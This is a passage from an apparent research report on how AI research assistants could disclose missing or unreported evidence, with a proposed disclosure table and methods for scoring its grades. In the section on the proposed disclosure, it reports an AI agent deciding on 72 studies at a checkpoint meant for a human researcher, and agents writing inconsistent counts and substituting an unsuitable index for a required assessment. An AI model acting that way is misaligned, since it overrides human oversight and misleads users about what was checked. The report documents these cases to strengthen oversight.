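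AI research assistants could reasonably grade only answers that depend on combining results from several studies. The length or wording of a question is a poor guide to whether its answer will depend on this. "Does magnesium save lives after a heart attack?" looks simple, but an answer based on the small early trials would have been wrong.

### Reactions to a paragraph on publication bias

Breuer, Stoll and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a disclosure about missing evidence in *A very first clue on the subject*. They ran four online focus groups in Germany with 15 laypeople, six psychological practitioners and five science communicators. Everyone read three plain-language summaries of psychological meta-analyses, on video games, psychotherapy for depression, and coping. The guideline for writing the summaries required a paragraph on possible publication bias.

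Many participants liked the openness about publication bias, funding and conflicts of interest. One said it showed that the text was not "some kind of lobbying". But some laypeople were disappointed or mistrustful when a possible bias limited the results. One no longer believed "in the whole thing" and would not use the summaries for other topics. Another read that more studies were needed and concluded that the results were useless.

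Readers mistrusted the summaries as well as the evidence, even though the summaries had reported the problem honestly. An AI company might therefore fear that users will leave an assistant that discloses gaps in the evidence for one that doesn't.

Participants in all three groups also wanted an overall statement or ranking of how reliable the results were. One layperson asked, "Are there reliable effects or not?" These requests are evidence that readers want some kind of grade, and they suggest that a paragraph describing a possible bias leaves readers unsure what to conclude. A missing-evidence grade would only partly give participants what they wanted, because they were asking about reliability in general.

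The study had 26 participants, mostly young and well educated, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It also had no comparison group that read the summaries without the paragraph, so it doesn't tell us whether the paragraph improved anyone's judgement.

### What readers assume when there is no label

*The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on how a label for the quality of evidence affects readers. The experiments used an infographic from *The Lancet* on whether eye protection prevents COVID-19. It showed the chance of infection or transmission falling from 16% without eye protection to 5.5% with it. The original graphic rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

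The first experiment randomly assigned 949 American adults to versions that described the evidence as "low" or "high" in either quality or certainty. On a seven-point scale, participants who saw "low" rated the information as less trustworthy (4.11, compared with 4.74) and eye protection as less effective (4.16, compared with 4.64). They were also less inclined to wear it. Using "quality" or "certainty" made no significant difference to these ratings. People who were better with numbers responded more strongly to the labels.

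For the second experiment, Schneider and colleagues recruited another 1,191 adults and added a version with no label. These are the average ratings out of seven:

| Rating | "Low" quality | No label | "High" quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

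People who saw no label gave trust and effectiveness ratings that differed significantly from those of the "low" group but not from those of the "high" group. Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality is slightly too strong. The unlabelled ratings are about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and the experiment could have missed a real difference between "high" and no label. The researchers acknowledge that readers may instead assume that evidence is of middling quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good.

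People who saw no label trusted this evidence more than people who saw its actual rating. If readers treat missing evidence similarly, an assistant that doesn't mention it will leave them overconfident whenever there is a high risk that it would change the conclusion.

A mistaken "low risk" grade might not give readers much false reassurance, since the "high" quality label raised trust by only about 0.2 points over no label. But Schneider and colleagues measured trust and intentions, and a grade could also affect whether people look for further evidence. Readers could also easily misunderstand an assistant that rates both quality and risk, because "low" is bad for quality but good for risk.

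The labels had little effect on what people planned to do. Intentions differed significantly between the "low" and "high" labels in the first experiment, but not in the second. The small effect might be appropriate, since eye protection is cheap and someone could reasonably wear it on weak evidence.

### How wording affects trust and understanding

People who publish statistics often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the *BBC News* website.

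In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. A control group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 in the control group, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence reduced trust in the number significantly, and it also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report.

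Combining the four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimate that a range lowers trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal statement of uncertainty lowers it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the field experiment, adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants and similarly found that a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

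This does not mean that ranges are better than words for every purpose. Readers had good reason to be warier of the sentence, because only the range showed how far off the estimate might be. Readers should also trust a number less when it is fragile. If unreported trials would probably change an assistant's conclusion, a disclosure that doesn't reduce trust has failed.

People also paid little attention to how wide the range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it in their second experiment, participants saw the number as about equally uncertain. Readers may therefore not notice whether an assistant reports a small possible change or a large one. Adding the vague word "estimated" to a figure had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought it was.

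These experiments concern the precision of a number, whereas missing evidence is a problem with the studies behind the number. Schneider's group tested something closer to that problem.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, measured understanding instead of trust. They ran parallel trials in the United States and Norway, using a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Some versions described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's standard wording, some in plain language, and some not at all. The analysis covered 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. The table shows how many people correctly understood the uncertainty about the benefit when the summary gave no margin of error:

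| Wording | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that people recognised that too little was known to be sure about the effects (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28), and the two intervals overlap considerably, so it is uncertain whether plain language is better than GRADE wording. Even with the best wording, about half of the Norwegians and nearly two-thirds of the Americans lacked a correct understanding. An unexplained technical label such as "some concerns" could do worse.

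### Hedged answers from AI

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The 301 participants judged how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were correct. Each participant judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice or trivia questions from the model's explanations. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses. Participants never saw these probabilities.

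When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have been more confident in the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence would have been higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. It therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

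Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which strongly affected readers' confidence. When the researchers kept only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, readers' judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulated an assistant that consistently matches its words to its confidence, but no participant used one.

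Longer explanations also made people more confident, without helping them tell which answers were correct. If a grade comes with written reasons, a long paragraph about registers and missing trials might make an answer seem more trustworthy simply because it is long.

When the hedges matched the model's confidence, participants' judgement improved, but they did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites more encouraging experiments by Kim, Xu and their colleagues, in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve accuracy as well as trust. The results may differ because a warning improves decisions only if people have another way to find the answer. When evidence is missing, a registration number or the name of an unsearched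 database would give readers somewhere to look.

However, readers may not look further. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with the help of a language model, compared several ways of displaying the model's uncertainty. When the display showed uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They also said they relied more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. The paper's conclusion mentions no drop in checking when the display gave one uncertainty rating for the whole answer, which is closer to a simple grade. A detailed grade with structured reasons might therefore discourage checking more than a simple grade would.

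An assistant can't base a missing-evidence grade on its confidence in its own answer. A model given only the published trials can assign high confidence to a conclusion that the unpublished ones would overturn, as they did for reboxetine.

### General warnings and repetition

Chatbots commonly carry a warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the diagnosis they had rejected. Those who saw a prominent warning changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

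The title overstates the result. The students were already sceptical of the advice, so the warning had little room to increase their scepticism. The estimate was also so imprecise that the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in it, but did not significantly change how right users thought they were or whether they planned to repair the conflict.

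Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but the gap is less clear than that suggests. The more explicit banners reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and users' belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are similar in size, although only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The effects on repairing the conflict were close to zero, which is better evidence of a gap.

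Flattery about a personal quarrel is also very different from an incomplete review of drug trials. The experiment is still a reason to measure what readers decide, because a missing-evidence grade could make them say they trust a conclusion less but still act on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people don't think the risk applies to them. Naming a completed trial with no reported results in the grade would at least show readers that the problem concerns the answer in front of them.

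Repetition could weaken any warning. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see constantly, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Kıyak's experiment covered only three cases and Ibrahim's only one conversation, so they cannot settle this. Grades that vary between answers should be harder to ignore than a fixed disclaimer, but if nearly every answer carried a warning, users might soon ignore them too.

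### A search statement or a range without a grade

An assistant could avoid many of these problems by reporting only what it searched. It would not have to guess about unseen studies, and readers could see which gaps may result from its own search. Some of Breuer's participants asked for such information, including search strategies and links to the included studies. These details would suit professional reviewers, who know why an unsearched register matters.

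Other readers would probably get less from it. Many of Enke's participants failed to adjust for hidden numbers in a simple averaging task. Working out how an unsearched database could change a conclusion about a drug's benefit is harder, because the reader has to estimate how many studies it contains and what they found.

In the invented shoulder example, an assistant could give a sensitivity range by reporting that the injection reduces pain by 14 points, or by about 8 if one large unreported trial found no effect. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that giving numbers like these would reduce readers' trust only slightly. But they also suggest that readers might react in much the same way to a range of 12 to 14, even though that range stays above the 10-point reduction that patients and doctors wanted and the range of 8 to 14 does not. Holst's group found that showing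 a margin of error helped people understand statistical uncertainty, but only 21% to 36% of those who saw one understood it correctly. The assistant should therefore say in plain words whether the range crosses the 10-point threshold.

Even then, the reader would not know how likely the unfavourable end of the range is. A grade is worth adding when the assistant has evidence about this, such as a completed trial large enough to change the conclusion whose results are years overdue. If it has only a lopsided funnel plot, it has no good basis for a grade and should give the range and the search statement without one.

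## Reporting standards and a proposed disclosure for AI assistants

The existing rules for reporting missing evidence cover published systematic reviews, not chatbot answers. Newer guidelines for reviewers who use AI hardly mention the subject. An assistant's disclosure could still take most of its parts from these texts.

### Missing results in PRISMA 2020

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* includes a 27-item checklist. Under item 14, reviewers describe any methods they used to assess the risk of bias due to missing results. Under item 21, they present these assessments "for each synthesis assessed".

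*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends that reviewers report how many people made the assessment, whether they worked independently, and how any sensitivity analyses compare with the main result. Two of its most useful suggestions are optional. One is a matrix showing which studies have results for which synthesis. The other is to list the studies with missing results under the forest plot (the chart that shows each study's estimate and confidence interval), so that readers can see which studies the average leaves out.

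The guide's model example for item 21 is a review of latrepirdine, an experimental Alzheimer's drug. Four trials measured patients' overall change on the same scale, but the reviewers could extract results from only one. In that trial of 183 patients, the drug produced a small but statistically significant benefit. The reviewers named the other three trials, called the evidence low quality because of imprecision and reporting bias, and drew no conclusion about this outcome. An assistant that repeated only the significant result would have given readers a very different impression.

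Under other PRISMA items, reviewers count the reports they couldn't retrieve (item 16a) and discuss the limits of their own search (item 23c). The guide also suggests listing potentially relevant studies whose full text they couldn't get. Under item 12, reviewers state any threshold they use to decide whether an effect is large enough to matter. PRISMA 2020 therefore covers most of what a missing-evidence grade needs, but no item requires reviewers to say whether the missing results could move the estimate across that threshold.

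The wording of items 14 and 21 also leaves a loophole. Reviewers must describe "any" methods they used and present results for the syntheses they assessed, so a team that assessed none doesn't have to say so. PRISMA is stricter about protocols and requires reviewers to state when they didn't prepare one.

*PRISMA-S*, a 16-item extension on literature searches, has a similar limit because it guides how reviewers report a search, not how they conduct it. A team that searched no trial register can comply by accurately describing what it searched. *Clinical trials registries are under-utilized in the conduct of systematic reviews* (2014) found that reviewers did not routinely search registers, even though the Cochrane handbook recommended it. Practice may have improved since, but the recent stem cell review by Hansen and colleagues also left out ClinicalTrials.gov.

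### AMSTAR 2 and compliance

The AMSTAR 2 checklist goes further than PRISMA because assessors use it to judge what the reviewers did. Item 15, as quoted in *Association between microbiological risk factors and neurodegenerative disorders*, covers whether reviewers who did a meta-analysis adequately investigated "publication bias (small study bias)" and discussed its likely impact on the results. It is one of seven critical items among the checklist's 16. According to *The efficacy and safety of complementary and alternative medicine for depression*, one critical flaw lowers a review's overall rating to "low", and a second lowers it to "critically low".

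The requirement to discuss the likely impact is valuable and close to what a missing-evidence grade would do. But the phrase "small study bias" encourages reviewers to use funnel plots, which are unreliable for most meta-analyses. For example, *Effects of exercise on balance in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026), an overview of published reviews, drew no firm conclusion about publication bias because each review had few trials and formal tests were available for only a minority of the associations it covered.

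Compliance seems to vary widely, though the available samples are small:

| Sample | Result |
|---|---|
| Nine reviews of vitamin D for knee osteoarthritis | Three met PRISMA item 14 and none met item 21 |
| 12 reviews of intermittent dieting | Six rated "critically low", mainly for failing AMSTAR 2 item 15 |
| 41 reviews of Chinese medicine for children's respiratory infections | Some fell short on AMSTAR 2 item 15, but 37 were still rated "moderate" |

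The vitamin D figures come from *Shining light on knee osteoarthritis* and the dieting figures from *Comparison of the Effects of Intermittent Energy Restriction and Continuous Energy Restriction* (2022). The Chinese medicine figures come from *Evidence quality assessment of traditional Chinese medicine* (2026). If its assessors followed the usual rules, failing a critical item ruled out a "moderate" rating, so at most four of the 41 reviews failed item 15 outright. The contrast with the dieting reviews may be due to stricter assessors as well as worse reviews.

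It is unclear whether the PRISMA checklist improves reporting. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* examined 131 reviews in emergency medicine journals. The odds of meeting item 14 were three times as high in reviews that used PRISMA 2020 as in the others (odds ratio 3.04, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 7.70). But this was the only significant difference among 41 items, and chance alone would produce about two.

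### What the AI guidelines add

Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed a checklist called PRISMA-trAIce, which they adapted from existing guidelines on reporting AI research. The article describes 14 items, but its table lists 17. Reviewers who use it report each AI tool's name and version, the prompts, how people checked the output, and how well the tool performed. They also separate the records that AI excluded from those that people excluded.

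The checklist is not an official PRISMA extension. In a letter titled *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) declined to endorse it on behalf of the PRISMA Executive because its developers had not followed the group's consensus process. They agreed that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools and said in August 2026 that an official version would appear "soon". Page also led development of ROB-ME, so the official guidance might cover missing results.

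*L-PRISMA* (Shailendra, Kadel and colleagues, 2026) proposes changes to both the review process and its reporting. Software scores each record by how closely its title and abstract match a statement of what the reviewers want. In the paper's example, a search returned 1,231 records. The software discarded the 182 with the lowest scores, sent the top 60 to people, and left 989 for AI to screen and summarise. This makes a broad search manageable, but it creates another way to lose evidence, because nobody reads the discarded abstracts. An assistant that filters records like this should disclose how many it discarded.

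*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) has a stronger empirical basis because it analysed 888 papers on automating reviews. Since 2023, 38.0% of papers that used software products have reported no evaluation of them, compared with 9.3% of papers that used language models. Zabaleta and Lin acknowledge that some of those products may have been evaluated elsewhere. Of 118 language-model papers with an entirely positive overall assessment, 52% still reported that the system fell short of the reliability it needed.

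Zabaleta and Lin propose 16 items that distinguish technical complexity from risk. Reviewers give more technical detail about more complex systems, but the amount of testing also depends on the possible consequences of a system's errors. An ordinary product that excludes studies by itself may need more testing than a team of AI agents that only drafts text for people to check. The same principle suits missing evidence, because a one-line answer about a drug can matter more than a long summary that nobody acts on.

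In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) propose another standard, which treats AI as an assistant whose work people can inspect and reverse. The most influential guidance is probably RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). According to slides hosted by the National Academies, its team began with a survey that drew 164 responses and grew to more than 30 authors from different organisations. Thomas describes RAISE's three documents, which cover recommendations for each role, how to build and evaluate AI tools, and how to choose and use them.

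Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence syntheses supported RAISE's aims in a 2025 *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. The statement holds authors responsible for their synthesis, including the decision to use AI. A summary on the UBC Wiki adds that authors should fully report any use of AI that "makes or suggests judgements". A missing-evidence grade is such a judgement, so an author who used one would have to report it.

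Guidance like this can also influence which products reviewers use. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose the two tools from 48 submissions, using a process aligned with RAISE. In selections like this, Cochrane could choose only tools that disclose missing evidence.

Chauhan's proposal for a "training corpus card" comes closest to addressing missing studies. Developers of AI systems that do research would list the system's sources, its cut-off date, whether it filters out retracted papers, and whether its own output can re-enter the collection. They would also report null-result coverage:

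null-result coverage = claims with null, negative or failed results ÷ all empirical claims in the collection

In Chauhan's example, an invented chemistry system has a coverage of 8%, which could mean that chemists hide their failures or that most of their experiments work. Even a collection with many null results may have none on the user's question. Coverage would be more useful if an assistant calculated it for the studies behind each answer. If none of those studies had a null result, as with the published trials of vilazodone, readers would have a reason to ask what is missing.

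None of these AI texts has an item on identifying unreported studies or results. These are the closest requirements:

| Text | Closest requirement |
|---|---|
| PRISMA-trAIce | Discuss how limitations of the AI tools may have influenced the findings |
| L-PRISMA | Document reports that reviewers could not retrieve |
| PRISMA-LLM | Explain how AI failures could affect the evidence or conclusions |
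| Joint position statement | Report AI use that makes or suggests judgements |
| Corpus card | Report the share of null results in the collection |

This is partly deliberate. Zabaleta and Lin, for example, intend PRISMA-LLM for use alongside PRISMA 2020, which already covers missing results. Under PRISMA 2020, reviewers who use an automated tool to assess the risk of bias due to missing results should report how it works, how its developers trained it, and how well it performs. At present they would have little to report on performance, because nobody seems to have tested an AI system on ROB-ME.

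These texts are all for people who write reviews or build research systems. No reporting standard covers the answer a chatbot gives when someone asks whether a treatment works.

### A proposed disclosure

No standards body has reviewed or adopted the disclosure proposed below, and it would need the kind of consensus process that PRISMA-trAIce lacked. An assistant would complete it for each main conclusion that depends on combining several studies.

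| Field | What to enter | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and threshold | The estimate, and the value at which the conclusion would change | PRISMA item 12 |
| Sources | What the assistant searched and when; what it could not reach or open; how many records it discarded unread | PRISMA-S, PRISMA items 16a and 16b, corpus card |
| Known missing results | Each study's identifier, size and completion date, and where the assistant looked for results | ROB-ME, PRISMA item 21 |
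| Grounds for suspecting other missing studies | For example, an unregistered field, a narrow search or a lack of null results | ROB-ME, corpus card |
| Likely direction of bias | Overstates the effect, understates it or unknown, with the reason | ROB-MEN |
| What would change the conclusion | How unfavourable the missing results would have to be, and how much unidentified evidence it would take | Sensitivity analysis |
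| Risk from unretrieved evidence | Grade and reasons | New |
| Risk from non-reporting bias | Grade and reasons | GRADE, ROB-ME |
| Who checked | The person, what they checked and when, or "nobody" | PRISMA item 14, joint position statement |

Ordinary software should fill in the numbers in the disclosure. When Cruz and colleagues audited the Sonnet run of PARIS, they found four different totals for the included papers: 114, 117, 123 and 125. They trace such errors to AI agents writing counts themselves instead of calculating them from the decision log. They also suggest reporting how much each missing source reduced coverage. For example, a user who reads "12 articles behind one publisher's paywall" can see which subscription would help.

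The last field should name a person because an AI system can appear to have had human oversight when it did not. In the Opus run, an AI agent decided on 72 borderline studies at a checkpoint meant for the researcher. Cruz and colleagues note that nothing in the system distinguished these decisions from human ones. If two people checked a grade, the field should also record any initial disagreement.

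The two risk fields are separate so that a reader can tell a poor search from selective reporting. If a registered trial has no matching article, the assistant should list it as "unreported or not found" and count it towards non-reporting bias until somebody finds a report.

### Grades and "not assessed"

Each grade would stand for a range of probabilities that the missing evidence would change the conclusion. A reasonable starting point is below 10% for "low", 10% to 30% for "moderate" and above 30% for "high". In Schmucker and colleagues' collection, significance changed 9% of the time, which would put a typical conclusion near the top of "low". Developers should revise these boundaries once they can compare grades with outcomes.

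The assistant should always state what the risk is and give its range, for example "risk that unreported results would change this conclusion: low (below 10%)". Otherwise readers could mistake "low" for a GRADE rating. Until a person has checked a "low" grade, the assistant should show only the calculation and the words "not yet checked".

The fourth option is "not assessed". An assistant must use it for non-reporting bias if it has not searched a trial register or an equivalent list compiled before the results were known. It should add one of three reasons: it did not search a register, no register exists, or the search found too little to support a judgement. This closes the loophole in PRISMA items 14 and 21, because the assistant can no longer leave the item blank.

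A symmetrical funnel plot or a good score on some other measure would not remove the requirement. AI systems may rely on such a score instead. In the Sonnet run, Cruz and colleagues found that the reviewing agent had accepted their index of corpus quality in place of a risk-of-bias assessment, although they had not designed the index for that purpose.

Under this rule, an assistant must withhold the grade even when it has good evidence of a gap without a register, such as an article that lists pain among its planned outcomes but gives no pain result. This may seem too strict, but the assistant can still report the gap under known missing results and calculate its possible effect. A register search will also often take less time than arguing for an exception.

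Developers might also skip register searches to avoid displaying a "high" grade. But users would see "not assessed" on every answer and could choose a competitor that does the searches.

### A completed example

The invented meta-analysis from earlier sections has an average effect of 0.26, with a threshold of 0.10 and two registered trials without results. To fill in the remaining fields, suppose that it combines six trials with about 400 participants, that a trial of 80 people is behind a paywall, and that a reviewer has checked the assistant's work.

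| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and threshold | The treatment has a worthwhile effect. The average is 0.26, and the conclusion changes if it falls below 0.10. |
| Sources | PubMed, Europe PMC and ClinicalTrials.gov, searched on 1 December 2026. No Chinese-language databases. One article (80 participants) behind a paywall. No records discarded unread. |
| Known missing results | Trial A (120 participants) and Trial B (80 participants), with register numbers and links. Both ended more than three years ago. No results in the register, and no article under the trial number, title or investigators' names. |
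| Grounds for suspecting other missing studies | Investigators register most trials in this field, but not all. Six trials are too few for a funnel plot. |
| Likely direction of bias | Probably overstates the benefit. The evidence for this is weak, because universities ran both trials and often leave results unreported. |
| What would change the conclusion | Trials A and B would have to show harm, with an average below −0.22. If they found no effect, the overall average would be 0.17. Unidentified studies averaging 0.05 would need about 1,300 participants, or about 900 if Trials A and B found no effect. |
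| Risk from unretrieved evidence | Low (below 10%). The paywalled trial alone would have to show an effect below −0.70. |
| Risk from non-reporting bias | Low (below 10%). The known missing trials would have to show harm, or unidentified trials would need at least twice as many participants as the reported ones. |
| Who checked | One reviewer repeated the search for both trials, emailed the investigators (no reply) and agreed with the grades on 3 December 2026. |

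The grade for non-reporting bias is still partly a judgement. Chance alone would rarely produce an average below −0.22, but a reviewer could reasonably choose "moderate" if they had grounds to suspect that investigators withheld the results because they were bad.

Separate grades can also hide a combined risk. Together, the paywalled trial and Trials A and B would change the conclusion if they averaged below −0.13. The chance of that is about 14% if the treatment does nothing, and almost zero if its true effect is 0.26. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely would put the combined risk at about 7%, still within "low" but closer to the boundary. An assistant should therefore calculate the effect of all known gaps together as well as separately.

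A conclusion can be uncertain even when the risk from missing evidence is low. With about 400 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.46, so the true effect could be below the threshold even if no study is missing. The disclosure should appear next to the confidence interval and any GRADE rating, so readers don't mistake it for an overall verdict.

If the assistant had searched only PubMed and Europe PMC, it would have reported the same average of 0.26 and missed Trials A and B. The entry for non-reporting bias would read "not assessed: no trial register searched". That is much less informative than the completed example, but it shows the reader that the next step is to search a trial register.

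### Quick answers and literature summaries

Few people who ask a chatbot a short question want a nine-row table. A quick answer needs only the most important fact about the missing evidence, with the full disclosure one click away. For the example, the assistant could write:

> Six trials suggest a worthwhile benefit. Two completed trials, with about half as many participants, have not reported results, but they would have to show harm to change this conclusion.

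If the assistant had not searched a register, the second sentence of the disclosure would be "I have not checked trial registers for unreported studies." Many quick answers would include this sentence at first, but unlike a general caveat, the assistant would drop it after doing the search.

A literature summary could include a short paragraph or list giving the sources, the known missing results, what would change the conclusion and the two grades. Many such summaries do not calculate an average, so the assistant can't say exactly how unfavourable the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. It can still compare the amount of missing evidence with the amount reported. In the example, the two unreported trials have a third of the participants in all eight trials, which is enough to mention. If they had 3%, they would rarely matter unless the evidence was very finely balanced.

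A full systematic review should include the whole table for each main outcome, along with the ROB-ME answers and the matrix of missing results. The review team could reuse most of this material for PRISMA items 14 and 21. If they rate the example at high risk of bias under ROB-ME but grade the risk to the conclusion as low, they should explain the difference, since the two ratings will look contradictory to many readers.

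The assistant should also do more checking when an error would have worse consequences. If a person deciding whether to start a drug asks a one-line question, the assistant should search a register before answering, even if it reports the result in one sentence. An overview of a debate for a student may need less checking but a longer answer.

### Fields without registers

Many fields have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov. In *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, written for a Norwegian ecology institute, Grainger and Singsaas say that standardised reporting is far more advanced in medicine than in ecology. Ecologists also rely heavily on grey literature, such as public agency reports. Grainger and Singsaas warn that AI search tools may favour well-published, Western or English-language research and miss some of this material.

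An assistant can sometimes find another list of studies that predates their results. Funders publish the grants they award, some researchers preregister their studies, and programmes such as TESS keep a record of every experiment they run. For a question about whether roadside fences reduce animal deaths, the assistant might look for transport agencies' lists of monitoring projects and check which projects have a published report. It can use such a list to identify known missing results, much as it would use a trial register, although the list may not include the outcomes the researchers planned to measure.

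Conference abstracts and dissertations may contain null results that never reached a journal, so an assistant should search them to reduce unretrieved evidence. But their authors already knew the results when they wrote them, so these sources can't show how many studies went unreported, and an assistant should not count them as equivalent to a register.

If no suitable list exists, the grade for non-reporting bias should be "not assessed: no register exists". The assistant can still calculate how strong selective publication would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, studies with significant favourable results would have to be more than nine times as likely to be published as the others. The assistant could add that Grainger and Singsaas's concerns about coverage apply, and name the languages and types of report it did not search.

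To interpret a ratio of nine, readers also need a benchmark, such as Mathur and VanderWeele's estimates for medicine and psychology. Ecology and many other fields may have no comparable estimate. In that case, the assistant should report the ratio, say that no benchmark exists, and leave the risk ungraded.

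## How to evaluate the disclosures

An assistant could fill in every field of this disclosure and still mislead people by describing searches it never ran or giving grades that don't predict which conclusions change. Nobody seems to have tested missing-evidence grades for either fault, but evaluators could adapt tests that researchers have run on GRADE ratings and AI agents.

### Scoring grades as forecasts

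A missing-evidence grade is a forecast, so evaluators can score it like a weather forecast, by comparing the grade with whether the conclusion later changed. In a hypothetical example, an assistant grades 100 reviews, and missing results then emerge that change 20 of the conclusions.

| Grade | Reviews | Conclusions that changed | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Some concerns | 30 | 6 | 20% |
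| High | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The grades are well calibrated here, because each share in the last column falls within the range proposed earlier for its grade (below 10% for low, 10% to 30% for middle and above 30% for high).

Discrimination is how well the grades separate conclusions that change from those that don't. A common measure is the C index. Pick one review whose conclusion changed and one whose conclusion didn't. The index is the probability that the review that changed had the higher grade, with ties counted as half. Here there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 possible pairs. The review that changed has the higher grade in 976 of them and the same grade in 428, so

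C = (976 + 214) ÷ 1,600 = 0.74

Guessing would give a C index of 0.5, and perfect grades would give 1. An assistant that gave every review a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated in this sample, but its C index would be only 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the conclusion changed and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the assistant forecast 8% for "low" reviews, 20% for "some concerns" and 50% for "high", the squared differences would add up to 3.68, 4.80 and 5.00 respectively. The total is 13.48, which gives a Brier score of 0.135. Forecasting 20% every time would score 0.16.

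These forecasts are certain to look calibrated because they are the rates observed in the same 100 reviews. Developers must estimate the rates from one set of reviews and score them on another, or they could miss serious overconfidence. Suppose the assistant sorted the reviews the same way but stated risks of 1%, 50% and 90%. Its C index would still be 0.74, but its Brier score would be 0.196, which is worse than the score for forecasting 20% every time.

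A hundred reviews is also a small test. With 4 changes among 50 "low" reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 19%. If the true rate is 8%, evaluators would need roughly 700 "low" reviews to show that it is below 10%. Even the improvement from 0.16 to 0.135 could be due to chance, since its confidence interval just includes zero.

### Hiding studies from a finished review

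Evaluators can get outcomes most quickly by deliberately creating gaps in the evidence. They take a finished review, set a threshold for its conclusion, and remove some of its studies from everything the assistant can search. After the assistant grades the risk, they put the studies back and check whether the conclusion crosses the threshold. The full review's conclusion is the reference standard.

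To imitate non-reporting bias, evaluators have to remove unfavourable studies more often than favourable ones. Removing studies at random mostly tests whether the assistant recognises an imprecise estimate. For example, a review might include 12 trials with significant favourable results and eight without. Hiding each of the eight with a probability of 75% leaves two on average, as if favourable trials were four times as likely to be published. Evaluators can then repeat the test with six randomly chosen trials hidden, to see whether the assistant gives a lower grade when the missing trials are less likely to change the conclusion. They should leave the hidden trials' register entries visible, without the results, or the assistant will have little basis for a grade.

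Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, did something similar with human reviewers. They used 37 Cochrane reports with outcomes rated as high-strength evidence to prepare 160 documents, each containing only part of the evidence, in chronological order. Pairs of professional reviewers graded each document using an American version of GRADE. The researchers then checked whether the estimate stayed stable as they added later studies.

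| Grade | Share of estimates that experts expected to stay stable | Share that stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 86% | 71% to 76%, depending on the definition |
| Insufficient | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

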